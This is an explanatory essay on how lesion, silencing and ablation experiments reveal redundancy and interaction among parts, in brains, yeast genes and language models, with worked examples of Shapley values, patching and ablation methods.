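To test whether another area has taken over a function, researchers can disrupt that area after the animal recovers and see whether the deficit returns. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) describes both outcomes. In 1917 Albert Leyton and Charles Sherrington removed the arm area of the motor cortex in primates, which were soon climbing and peeling bananas again. Removing the neighbouring cortex, and then the motor cortex of the other hemisphere, did not impair the recovered arm again. Around 1950 Paul Glees and Jonathan Cole removed much smaller areas, which controlled a monkey's thumb or finger. The monkeys learned to open puzzle boxes again, but removing the surrounding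 cortex brought the weakness back.

The size of the original lesion may explain the difference. Glees and Cole left nearby tissue that was still connected to the spinal cord and could take over, while Leyton and Sherrington had probably destroyed nearly all such tissue for the arm. Their negative result shows only that whatever took over was not in the areas they later removed. A positive result also needs a control, because removing the second area might cause the same weakness in an animal whose first area is intact.

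Harder tests can also expose a hidden deficit, as the cold did with Cannon's cats. Lopes and colleagues trained rats without a motor cortex to cross an obstacle course, and on many measures these rats did as well as normal ones. But when the obstacles unexpectedly gave way underfoot, the rats with lesions had clear difficulty responding.

Drugs can provide a similar challenge. In *Contrasting effects of selective lesions of nucleus accumbens core or shell*, Murphy, Robinson and colleagues (2008) destroyed either the core or the neighbouring shell of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain involved in motivation. The rats had to wait for a light and then poke their noses into a hole for food. The final comparison included eight rats with core damage, nine with shell damage and 12 that had sham surgery.

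After two weeks of recovery, the rats without a core missed more trials than the others, but only for the first four days of testing. The researchers found almost no harm from either lesion when they shortened the flashes, lengthened the waits or reversed the rule so that a rat got food only if it held back. They then gave the rats amphetamine, which makes normal rats poke too early. On the drug, rats without a core were more impulsive than normal rats, and rats without a shell were less impulsive.

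The drug therefore revealed opposite effects of two lesions that had looked almost equally harmless. The brain may have been compensating for the lesions all along, or the drug may have engaged parts that contribute little to the ordinary task, since amphetamine raises dopamine, which acts in the nucleus accumbens. Temporarily silencing the core or the shell in undrugged rats with intact brains would help to distinguish these explanations, because silencing an idle part should have no immediate effect on the task.

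## Disrupting several parts together

To see how two parts share a job, a researcher has to disrupt them together as well as separately. If a couple each carry a key to their front door and one key goes missing, they can still get in. Anyone who judged a key by what its loss prevents would therefore conclude that neither key opens the door. A safe-deposit box often needs two keys, the customer's and the bank's. Losing either one keeps the box shut, so by the same test, each key would get full credit for opening it.

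Let v be performance when only the parts in brackets are working, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The front door is an OR case because either key A or key B opens it, while the deposit box is an AND case because it needs both keys.

| Working parts | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Removing A from the intact system lowers performance by v(AB) − v(B), which is 0 for OR (the front door) and 1 for AND (the deposit box). Removing B lowers it by the same amount. Both systems have 1 unit of performance to explain, but the drops from the single ablations add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND.

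Holding the rest of the system at its normal activity, which exposed the missing heater's contribution, helps only when the other part responds to the loss. If a hospital's mains supply fails, its generator starts. Keeping the generator off, as it normally is, would leave the hospital dark and show what the mains supply contributes. Some attention heads in language models, called backup heads, behave much like the generator. But a spare key does nothing different when the other key goes missing. Losing one key has no direct or total effect, so there is no compensation to uncover, and the keys' importance shows only when both are removed.

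### Dividing the credit

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the people who took part. The same rule works for the parts of a system. Start with every part switched off, switch them on one at a time in some order, and credit each part with the change in performance when it comes on. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With two parts there are only two orders:

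- Shapley value of A = ½ × [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(AB) − v(B)]
- OR: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½
- AND: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

B also gets one half in each case. Shapley values always add up to the difference in performance between the intact system and the system with every part disrupted, so the total is 1 in both cases instead of 0 or 2.

Shapley values also recover effects that feedback hides. In the house with three heaters and a disturbance of 10, the deviation is 10 with no heaters, 2.5 with one, 1.43 with two and 1 with all three. The first heater to come on therefore removes 7.5 units, the second 1.07 and the third 0.43. Each heater is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its Shapley value is the average of these amounts, 3. That equals the direct effect found earlier by holding the other two steady, although the match depends on the heaters being identical.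 Adding up the effects of single ablations would account for only 1.29 of the 9 units that the heaters remove together.

What the Shapley value doesn't show is how the parts combine. Each front-door key and each deposit-box key gets one half, but losing one is harmless in one case and ruinous in the other. A different sum on the same four measurements separates them:

- interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)
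- OR: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1
- AND: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1

This is how much B's presence changes A's contribution. It is zero when the contributions add, negative when the parts can substitute for each other, and positive when they depend on each other.

A researcher looking for redundant parts might replace the average in Shapley's rule with the minimum. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, consider three measurements in a chain, each equal to the one before plus noise, and an outcome that depends directly on the last. Once the last is known, the other two do not improve a prediction of the outcome, yet they receive 39 per cent of the total Shapley value because they are informative in orders where they come first. Zheng and Raskutti therefore score each part by its smallest credit in any order and call the part redundant if that score is zero.

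This works as long as a part that adds nothing to some set of parts also adds nothing to any larger set. The deposit box breaks that condition because the customer's key does nothing until the bank's key is in place. The customer's key therefore has a smallest credit of zero, and the method would label it redundant even though the box can't be opened without it. For statistical prediction, Zheng and Raskutti prove the condition from assumptions that include Faithfulness. For attention heads and other units of a neural network, they assume that a unit contributes nothing only if adding it leaves the network's internal representation unchanged, which rules out AND cases.

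### Two motor areas in the mouse

Morandell and Huber (2017), in *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, silenced two areas of the mouse's motor cortex separately and together. The caudal forelimb area (CFA) and the rostral forelimb area (RFA) both help to control the opposite forepaw. The mouse held a small joystick that vibrated for one second at a frequency that indicated whether to push or pull. One second after the vibration ended, a beep sounded, and the mouse had one second to respond. On about a third of the trials, a laser shining through the skull activated inhibitory neurons, which silenced the surrounding cortex during one stage of the task.

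Silencing the areas after the beep made the mice respond on fewer trials.

| Silenced during the answer period | Trials answered |
|---|---|
| Neither | 83.6% |
| CFA | 58.2% |
| RFA | 66.0% |
| Both | 38.6% |

Silencing both areas had a significantly larger effect than silencing either one. Morandell and Huber suggest that the weaker effects of single silencing might reflect redundancy or compensation. But silencing CFA alone caused a drop of 25.4 percentage points, silencing RFA alone caused a drop of 17.6, and silencing both caused a drop of 45.0. The two single drops add up to 43.0, so the interaction is only −2 points, about what one would expect if the areas contributed independently. Since independent contributions would also make a joint ablation more damaging than a single one, greater damage alone is not evidence of a backup.

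The delay period looks more like an OR case. Silencing both areas while the mouse waited lowered d′, a measure of how well its choices matched the vibration, from 2.1 to 0.9 (p = 0.025). Silencing CFA or RFA alone had no significant effect (p = 0.130 and 0.181). Morandell and Huber conclude that only combined silencing affected choice at this stage. However, a significant effect can be similar in size to a non-significant one, and when they compared joint with single silencing directly, neither difference was significant (p = 0.197 and 0.128).

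The comparison is also uneven because the joint results come from five mice and the single results from nine, and the laser delivered 9 milliwatts to a single area but only 3 to each area of a pair. The lower power makes it less likely that joint silencing did more damage just by reaching more tissue, but it may also have made the interaction look smaller than it was. A clean estimate of the interaction would require testing all four conditions in the same animals at the same power.

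### Two copies of a plan

The evidence for an OR arrangement is better in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), which overlaps with RFA and exists in both hemispheres. In the usual experiment, a mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits, and then licks to the left or right for water. While it waits, many ALM neurons fire at different rates depending on which way it is about to lick, so this selectivity indicates the mouse's plan.

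In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) silenced ALM for part of the wait before the signal to lick. When they silenced ALM in one hemisphere, its selectivity disappeared, then quickly returned once the laser was off. Silencing 58 per cent of ALM on one side with a spot of light had little effect on the mice's choices, provided the light ended at least 0.3 seconds before the signal. When they silenced ALM in both hemispheres, selectivity did not recover. *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (Janelia Research Campus, 2016) reports that these mice performed the task poorly.

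Those results are consistent with two copies of the plan, either of which is enough. Li and colleagues then cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, and silenced one side again. The undisturbed side kept its plan, but the silenced side no longer recovered it. So each hemisphere can hold the plan independently, and a hemisphere that loses it gets it back from the other. Joint silencing alone would not have revealed that the plan is restored this way.

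A follow-up found this organization in only some mice. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres of 39 mice while silencing one at a time. On average, brief silencing of one hemisphere lowered correct choices only from 83.9 to 77.3 per cent. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its plan while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left ALM erased the plan on both sides and it did not return, whereas silencing the right ALM had little effect on the left.

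In mice of the second kind, the right hemisphere holds a copy of the plan that depends on the left hemisphere's. If the left side can maintain the plan alone and the right side cannot, then v is 1 for both sides or the left only, and 0 for the right only or neither, so the interaction is zero. Recordings from undisturbed mice of either kind show the plan in both hemispheres, so finding the same information in two places does not establish that one can replace the other. The arrangement also depended on training. When Chen and colleagues moved the pole to the left side of the mouse's face, the right hemisphere became dominant.

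*Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* applies the same reasoning to two connected areas. If each area maintains a choice independently, activity should recover quickly after one is briefly disrupted. If one area determines the choice for the whole network, disrupting it should leave a lasting bias. The paper reports that briefly silencing the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, left a lasting bias in ALM.

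Silencing both sides of a structure can still leave other regions able to substitute for it. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, premotor activity recovered even after the cerebellum was disrupted on both sides, perhaps because other regions still held the information.

The interaction can also change during an experiment. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, Sato and colleagues (2019) repeatedly silenced a motor area on one side of the mouse brain. On the first day the mice could hardly make movements toward the opposite side. Over the following days they recovered, and more neurons in the unsilenced hemisphere came to represent those movements. Silencing that hemisphere as well brought the deficit back. A researcher who ran the joint test only at the end would find that either hemisphere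 was enough, though this had not been true a few days earlier.

### Yeast genes in pairs

Geneticists have tested pairs on a far larger scale. Brewer's yeast has about 6,000 genes, most of which can be deleted individually without killing the cell. For *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) crossed strains automatically to make more than 23 million double mutants and measured how well each grew. For genes the cell cannot live without, they used versions that work poorly at a raised temperature, and grew the cells at a temperature that slowed their growth without killing them.

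Two genes interact if the double mutant grows better or worse than expected from the single mutants. Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative interactions, in which it grows worse, and about 350,000 positive ones. In the extreme negative case, called synthetic lethality, the cell survives losing either gene but not both. Only about 4 per cent of the double mutants showed either kind of interaction, so a gene that seems dispensable usually remains so when a second, randomly chosen gene is missing too.

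Whether two disruptions interact depends on how their combined effect is predicted. Yeast geneticists usually multiply. If one deletion cuts growth to 90 per cent of normal and another to 80 per cent, they expect 72 per cent from the pair, where adding the losses would give 70. The gap is wider for larger effects. Two deletions that each halve growth should leave 25 per cent by multiplication and nothing by addition, so a double mutant that grows at 25 per cent shows no interaction by the first rule and a positive one by the second. In the mouse's motor areas, multiplication predicts that mice with both areas silenced would answer 45.9 per cent of trials. They answered 38.6 per cent, so the interaction is −7 points, compared with −2 by addition. Neither rule is right for every system, and a researcher who picks one after seeing the data can reach either conclusion.

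A negative interaction can arise because one gene does the other's job, or because each loss uses up some of the cell's spare capacity. Positive interactions are even less specific. Two genes in the same pathway can interact positively, because once deleting the first has blocked the pathway, deleting the second makes no further difference. But Costanzo and colleagues report that many positive interactions reflect general regulation of the cell rather than a shared function.

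The whole pattern of interactions was more informative. Each gene has a profile, which lists the genes it interacts with and how strongly, and genes whose proteins belong to the same complex or pathway tend to have similar profiles. Grouping genes by profile reproduced much of the cell's known organization, from individual complexes up to compartments. Researchers can therefore guess what a gene does even when deleting it alone has no visible effect, but only if they already know what other genes in its group do.

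### Duplicates and substitutes

Two parts are redundant if they are duplicates, like the couple's keys. They are degenerate if they differ in structure but can produce the same result, like a key and an unlocked window, which can both let someone into a house. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy is common at every level of biology and that people often call it redundancy by mistake.

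A joint ablation on a single task cannot distinguish duplicate parts from degenerate ones. Suppose people can enter one house by unlocking the door or climbing through the window, and another only by unlocking the door with either of two identical keys. In both houses, people can still get in after losing one option but not after losing both, so the interaction is −1. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter has to vary the task or the conditions and disrupt one part at a time again. Duplicates are interchangeable, so losing either should have the same effect under any condition. Degenerate parts overlap only to some extent, so losing one can matter when losing the other does not. For example, someone carrying a sofa into the first house needs the door, so removing the key stops them but locking the window does not.

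The mouse's two forelimb areas don't have identical functions, though they may share some. Silencing either one reduced the number of responses, but only silencing the caudal forelimb area (CFA) made the paw slip off the joystick and the digits open at the wrong time.

Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, grew yeast deletion strains in 1,144 tests with different chemicals and environmental stresses. About 80 per cent of deletions have no obvious effect in rich medium, but 97 per cent measurably affected growth in at least one condition. This suggests that backups in yeast are mostly partial, because if most dispensable genes had perfect duplicates, deleting one copy should rarely have mattered in any condition. The result does not prove this, since stress can also expose a duplicate if one copy alone cannot meet the extra demand, as load did with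 the heaters. For any particular pair of genes, it would help to know whether the two deletions do harm in the same conditions, as expected for duplicates, or in different ones.

### When a second lesion restores the function

In the examples so far, removing a second part has made things worse or left them unchanged. In 1966 the American neuroscientist James Sprague reported a case where it helped. He removed a large area of visual cortex from one side of a cat's brain, and the cat stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of its visual field. He then removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, and the cat began turning towards objects in the blind half again. The recovery was incomplete, but for simplicity the table counts it as full.

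| Right visual cortex | Left superior colliculus | Turns to objects on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Removed | Intact | 0 |
| Intact | Removed | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

No set of fixed contributions fits these four rows. The cortex would have to contribute 1, because removing it from an intact cat lowers performance by 1, but also 0, because removing it from a cat that has already lost the left colliculus changes nothing. We can make the numbers fit by assuming that the colliculus contributes −1 and that a normal cat is already at the maximum. But concluding from this that the function of the left colliculus is to stop the cat from noticing things on its left would be the mistake Gregory described with the howling radio.

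The accepted explanation is that each colliculus can direct the animal towards the opposite side, helped by the visual cortex on the same side. Each also receives inhibition from across the midline. When the right cortex is removed, the right colliculus loses much of its excitation but is still inhibited, so it stops working even though it is undamaged, a form of diaschisis. The second lesion removes the inhibition, and the right colliculus starts working again. Sprague also got the cats to respond by cutting the fibres that cross between the two colliculi. Later experiments by Sprague, Alan Rosenquist and colleagues traced the inhibition to fibres that cross there but come from elsewhere, notably the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure. The original removal of the left colliculus therefore seems to have worked partly by damaging fibres passing through it.

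Slow reorganization after surgery cannot fully explain why a second disruption can restore function. In 1996 Stephen Lomber and Bertram Payne temporarily cooled part of the visual cortex in one hemisphere in cats, and the animals ignored objects on the opposite side. When the researchers also cooled the matching area in the other hemisphere, the cats responded to objects on both sides again.

The summary numbers are also easy to misread here. By the formulas above, the cortex has a Shapley value of ½ and the colliculus −½. These correctly add up to zero, since a cat without either part does as well as an intact one. The interaction is +1, the same as for the deposit box, even though the two keys cooperate and the colliculus helps silence its counterpart. Someone who reported only the interaction would describe the cat as an AND case. All four measurements are needed to see that removing both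 parts leaves the behaviour in place.

### Too many combinations

Two parts have four subsets, and n parts have 2 to the power n. Testing every subset takes 1,024 measurements for ten parts, about a million for 20, and about 8 followed by 90 zeros for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. A measurement in a language model can take a fraction of a second, so researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons, but not of a whole network.

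Researchers can instead estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Suppose there are 20 parts, and performance lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when a part is switched on. A thousand random orders then take about 19,000 measurements and give each part's value with a standard error of at most 0.016. Quadrupling the sample halves the error. This is practical in a simulation but infeasible in monkeys, where testing each new subset might require another operation.

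Alon Keinan, Claus Hilgetag and colleagues turned this into a neuroscience method called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004). An experimenter disrupts various sets of parts, records performance each time, and calculates or estimates the Shapley values. If the experimenter hasn't tested some sets, a statistical model fitted to the others can predict their results, but it may miss a surprise like Sprague's. The method also measures interactions in systems with more than two parts. It treats a pair as a single part, finds the pair's Shapley value, and subtracts the value each member has when the other is missing. Keinan and colleagues tried the method on a computer model of a nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated brain areas.

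Another option is to test pairs first. Twenty parts make 190 pairs. Yeast's 6,000 genes make about 18 million, and Costanzo and colleagues showed that testing that many is feasible. Triples of yeast genes would number about 36 billion. But testing only pairs can miss a great deal. If any one of three parts is enough to perform a function, ablating one or two of them will have no effect on it, and the function will seem to be somewhere else.

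Researchers can also use what they know to choose which parts to disrupt together. The two halves of ALM were an obvious pair because the corpus callosum connects them, and genes with similar sequences are natural candidates too. Researchers can also disrupt one part, see which others become more active, and disrupt those next, much as Sato and colleagues did with the unsilenced hemisphere. This finds backups that become more active after the first disruption, but misses those whose activity doesn't change. Choosing by connections can also miss backups, since two pathways can lead to the same muscle without being connected to each other.

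In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag studied a network that played a classic arcade game and was small enough to check thoroughly. They disrupted its units and connections one at a time, then in many combinations, which they analysed with Shapley values. The single lesions gave a biased picture of what the units and connections contributed, and missed details that appeared when several were disrupted at once.

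The network is a fair test of whether the two methods disagree, because the experimenters can repeat any measurement. It is less decisive about which method is right, because there is no separate record of what each unit contributes. Calling the single ablations biased therefore means accepting the Shapley value as the standard. That is reasonable for dividing up the total score, since the effects of single ablations fail to add up to the total even for two keys, but a single ablation already gives the correct prediction of what happens when one unit breaks.

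## Choosing how to switch off a component of a neural network

To switch off a component of a language model, such as an attention head, an experimenter has to choose numbers to replace its output. This is because every later layer computes from the running sum in the residual stream, which normally includes that output. Adding nothing is also a choice, since it amounts to supplying zeros, and the later layers were trained on sums that included the head's usual output.

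The method used to switch off a component can change the conclusion about what it does. Suppose a component outputs 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural. One later unit makes the model produce a verb, but only if the component's output is above 3. Another picks "is" if the output is below 5 and "are" if it is above 5. Half the prompts have singular subjects.

| Method | Value supplied | Does the model produce a verb? | Is it the right verb? |
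|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4 or 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Zero ablation | 0 | No | – |
| Mean ablation | 5 | Yes | Half the time, by guessing |
| Resample ablation | The output on a random prompt | Yes | Half the time |
| Patching from a matched prompt | 6 instead of 4, or 4 instead of 6 | Yes | Never |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least harm, here 5 | Yes | Half the time, by guessing |

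Zero ablation stops the verb unit on every prompt, which suggests that the component is vital for producing verbs. Mean ablation leaves the unit working and removes only the information carried by the difference between 4 and 6. Both results are accurate. The component's steady level is permissive, because any constant above 3 would keep the verb unit working, while the difference between 4 and 6 is instructive.

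### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation tests what happens when a model loses everything a component supplies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, divides a head's output into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average on each prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. When zero ablation misleads, it usually overstates a component's importance, because zero may be far from any output the component ever produces. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

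Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to calculate how far from neutral a replacement is. They take two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. If the component puts out a on the first prompt and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then replacing a with v gives a dose of:

- dose = 2 × (m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the output unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 supplies the other prompt's output. In the verb example, replacing 4 with 0 gives a dose of 2 × (5 − 0) / (6 − 4) = 5, and replacing 6 with 0 gives −5. So zero ablation supplies an extreme version of "singular" on every prompt instead of erasing the information about the subject. The only reason we don't notice is that the model has stopped producing verbs.

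Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, and tests whether the behaviour depends on how the output varies within that set. By Ahmad and colleagues' measure, it is roughly neutral on average, but not for every pair of prompts. For example, if the mean is 5 and the component outputs 5.3 and 5.5 on a pair of prompts, the dose for the first prompt is 4.

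The result of mean ablation also depends on the reference set. If every prompt in it calls for a verb, the mean still indicates that a verb comes next, and a component that only signals this will appear to do nothing. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation barely distinguished heads important for reasoning from heads important in the original model, since removing either set lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The mean can also be a value that the component never produces. Suppose a component normally outputs 2 or 8, one later unit responds to values below 4, and another responds to values above 6. A mean of 5 activates neither, so mean ablation has the same problem as zero ablation.

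Resample ablation avoids such values by replacing the component's output with its real output on another, randomly chosen prompt. It tests whether the behaviour survives when the component's output is unrelated to the current prompt. However, the replacement carries information from the other prompt, which is usually wrong for the current one. In the verb example, a value of 5 leaves the model's prediction split between verbs, while a value of 6 after a singular subject makes it predict the wrong verb with high confidence.

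Resampling replaces a component's output with a randomly drawn one, so the experimenter needs to use many draws or keep the same draw in every condition. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which compares intact networks with already damaged ones, drew one replacement for each head and used it in both. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation.

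### Patching from a matched prompt

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts and copies a component's output from one run into the other. (Resampling is a version of this with a random second prompt.) The prompts usually differ only in the information under study. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives an example for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The first prompt, "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", should be completed with two digits above 12. The second prompt changes the first year to 1801, which removes nearly all the restriction on the answer and leaves the other words in place.

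Patching tests whether a component carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts, so it does not test for information they share. If the prompts ask where the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are, a component that signals "the answer is a city" outputs the same value for both, and patching it has no effect. Matched prompts are also hard to write for more general abilities such as common sense, because it is unclear what single change would remove the need for common sense from a question and leave everything else the same.

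*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the direction of the patch matters. Noising copies an output from the altered prompt into the normal run to test whether the original output was necessary. Denoising copies an output from the normal run into the altered one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. In an OR case, such as the couple's two house keys, either key opens the door. Taking one away changes nothing, so noising misses the key's role, but giving one to someone with none opens the door, so denoising finds it. In an AND case, such as the deposit box, both keys are needed. Taking either away keeps the box shut, so noising finds the key's role, but giving back just one does not open the box, so denoising misses it.

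Supplying wrong information can do more harm than supplying none. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared the two in GPT-2 small as it recalled facts. For both groups of components the paper examined closely, swapping in the output from another prompt had a larger effect than replacing the output with zero or the mean. The size of the effects depended on the method, but all three methods ranked the first layer's MLP as the most important component.

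### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguished two ways a replacement can do harm: deletion, which removes information about the current prompt, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state it never encountered in training. They wanted to measure deletion alone, so they asked what the best the model could do without the component was. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the task. They find this constant by starting from the component's mean output and adjusting it in small steps.

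The loss is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Suppose the model in the verb example normally gives the right verb a probability of 0.88, which is a loss of 0.13. With a constant of 5, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With resampling, the right verb gets 0.88 half the time and 0.12 the other half, so the average loss is 1.12. Neither replacement contains any information about the current subject, so the extra 0.43 from resampling is due to spoofing.

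No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its damage is an average of theirs. Li and Janson tested how much this matters with sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small should finish this example with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. By this standard, most of the damage that the older methods measured came from the replacement value.

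The method of switching off a component also affected where a function appeared to be. To locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, earlier researchers hid the subject of a sentence by adding random noise, then restored parts of the model one group at a time. With noise, the best group of five attention layers recovered 20.2 per cent of the model's usual probability for the right answer, and groups in the middle of the network averaged 7.0 per cent. When Li and Janson hid the subject with an optimal constant instead, the figures were 42.6 and 1.7 per cent, which points much more clearly to a particular place.

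Optimal ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because a constant can reflect what most prompts have in common even though it carries no information about an individual prompt. If nine out of ten subjects are singular, a constant slightly below 5 gets 90 per cent of the verbs right, even though the component may be the model's only source of information about the subject. The method also supplies the component's steady level without counting it as part of the component's contribution, so it never shows that the verb unit depends on that level. The experimenter also has to find a new constant for each component, task and combination.

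This may be why the older methods remain common. Since 2024, researchers have more often repeated an experiment with a second replacement. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation, while a general measure fell by 1.0 per cent with either. Because the two methods gave such similar results, the deficit is unlikely to have come from zero being an odd value.

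### Ablating, editing and retraining

People use the word "ablation" for three different experiments:

1. Replacing a component's output while the model runs. The weights stay as they were, and the change can be limited to one prompt or even one token. This shows what the trained network loses on that run.
2. Editing the weights. The change then applies to every prompt and token, so it shows how the altered network behaves in general.
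3. Training a new network without the component. This shows whether a network of that design can learn the task some other way.

The first two methods can be equivalent. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that removing a direction from one component's activation has the same effect on the rest of the network as removing it from the matrix that turns the activation into the component's output. In five small trained networks, the two methods never differed by more than 0.00001 logits. When Khemais estimated the direction from different data for one of the methods, the gap rose to as much as 6.6 logits. So if two such experiments disagree about a single component, they may have removed slightly different directions.

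Trying a different replacement value for weights is a weaker check than trying a different replacement for a component's output. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged a model's weights to imitate language disorders caused by brain injury. Setting the weights to the average of their matrix gave almost the same results as setting them to zero, but that average was very close to zero. If all of an MLP's output weights are nearly zero, its output is too, so comparing these two replacements cannot show whether a zero output is a fair replacement.

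### Where patching and weight ablation disagree

Ablation and patching measure different quantities even in a very simple network. Suppose two components each add +1 to a score on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, and the model outputs "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. The total is 2 on A and −1 on B.

- Patching one component from A into B gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the answer changes to "yes".
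- Ablating one component on B gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the answer is still "no".

Patching either component changes the answer, but ablating either one does not. Khemais proves the general rule for networks in which each component adds its own fixed contribution. Patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, while ablation changes it by the contribution on the current prompt. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other, and ablation can also change the answer when patching does not. For example, patching a component that adds −3 on both prompts does nothing, but ablating it on B can reverse the answer.

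In this example, patching has a strong effect and ablation a weak one, even though no other component adjusts. Researchers who see this pattern often suspect that later components have made up for the loss, and in other cases they may be right.

A trained network showed a similar gap. Khemais trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to look up a value from a list of keys. A marker indicated whether the prompt contained the key itself or a coded version that the network had to decode first. In one network, patching a single MLP's output between the two kinds of prompt changed the answer 85 per cent of the time. Removing the same MLP's contribution by editing weights still left 57 per cent of answers correct. That is a substantial loss, but much smaller than the patching result would lead someone to expect.

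The simple rule becomes less reliable when the experimenter removes several components, because later components use the output of earlier ones. In another of these networks, removing part of one attention head made the model decode keys on 93 per cent of the plain prompts, which needed no decoding, though it still got 96.3 per cent of the coded prompts right. When part of the same layer's MLP was also removed, the model failed to decode on 97.7 per cent of coded prompts but got 99.7 per cent of plain ones right. As with Sprague's cats, the second lesion repaired the first deficit, although here it created a new one.

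Khemais measured how much removing one part changed what the other parts did, and compared this with how well the simple rule predicted the result. In the first 14 tests, a clear threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it did not hold when Khemais applied it to 25 more. Across all 39 tests, predictions still tended to be worse when interactions were larger (a rank correlation of −0.83), but no cut-off separates the cases where the simple rule is safe to use.

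### When retraining gives a different answer

Researchers knew before 2025 that removing something from a trained network could lead to different conclusions than training a network without it. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues tested methods for identifying which parts of an input a network relies on. Retraining the network after removing those parts from the inputs overturned the ranking of the methods. When a component is ablated, the remaining components still use weights they learned alongside it, whereas a retrained network learns all its weights without it.

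In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (August 2026) found that the gap was about tenfold in sequence labelers, networks that label each position in a sequence. The main task was to decide which of two ancestral populations each position on a chromosome came from. The network had nine stacked blocks. The first block took input from 9 neighbouring positions, and each further block roughly doubled that range, up to 2,049 of the 4,096 positions.

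The measured contribution of the long-range blocks depends on how they are removed. On simulated chromosomes, removing them from the trained network lowered accuracy by 0.351, but a network trained without them was only 0.042 less accurate. On real human chromosomes, the losses were 0.292 and 0.018, a sixteenfold difference.

The cause was normalization, a step that keeps a network's numbers in a manageable range by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. If the network calculates the average along the whole sequence, each normalized value depends on every position, including those far beyond the range of the blocks. For example, subtracting the average turns a position's evidence of 0.5 into 0.3 in a sequence that averages 0.2, but into −0.3 in one that averages 0.8. Ancestry comes in long runs, so knowing which population is more common overall is often enough to label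 a single position.

Each block contains its own normalization layer, so removing the long-range blocks also removes part of this path. The remaining weights expect the information to arrive by the old route and can't make up for the loss. A network trained without those blocks learns to get the same information from the normalization layers it still has. Tian tested this explanation by changing only how the network normalized:

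| Averages used in normalization | Loss from ablation | Loss when retrained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| From the same position | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Fixed after training | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| Along the sequence | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| Along the sequence and across groups of channels | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

This is strong evidence that averaging along the sequence causes the disagreement, because nothing else differs between the rows. It is weaker evidence that ablation gave the blocks credit for the shared path. The loss from ablation is much the same in every row, and only how well a network can learn to manage without the blocks changes. The trained network may have relied on its long-range blocks even though normalization could have replaced them. Also, guessing scores 0.5 on this task, so the ablated networks could hardly have done worse. It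 would help to restrict the long-range filters to their own positions but leave their normalization layers in place.

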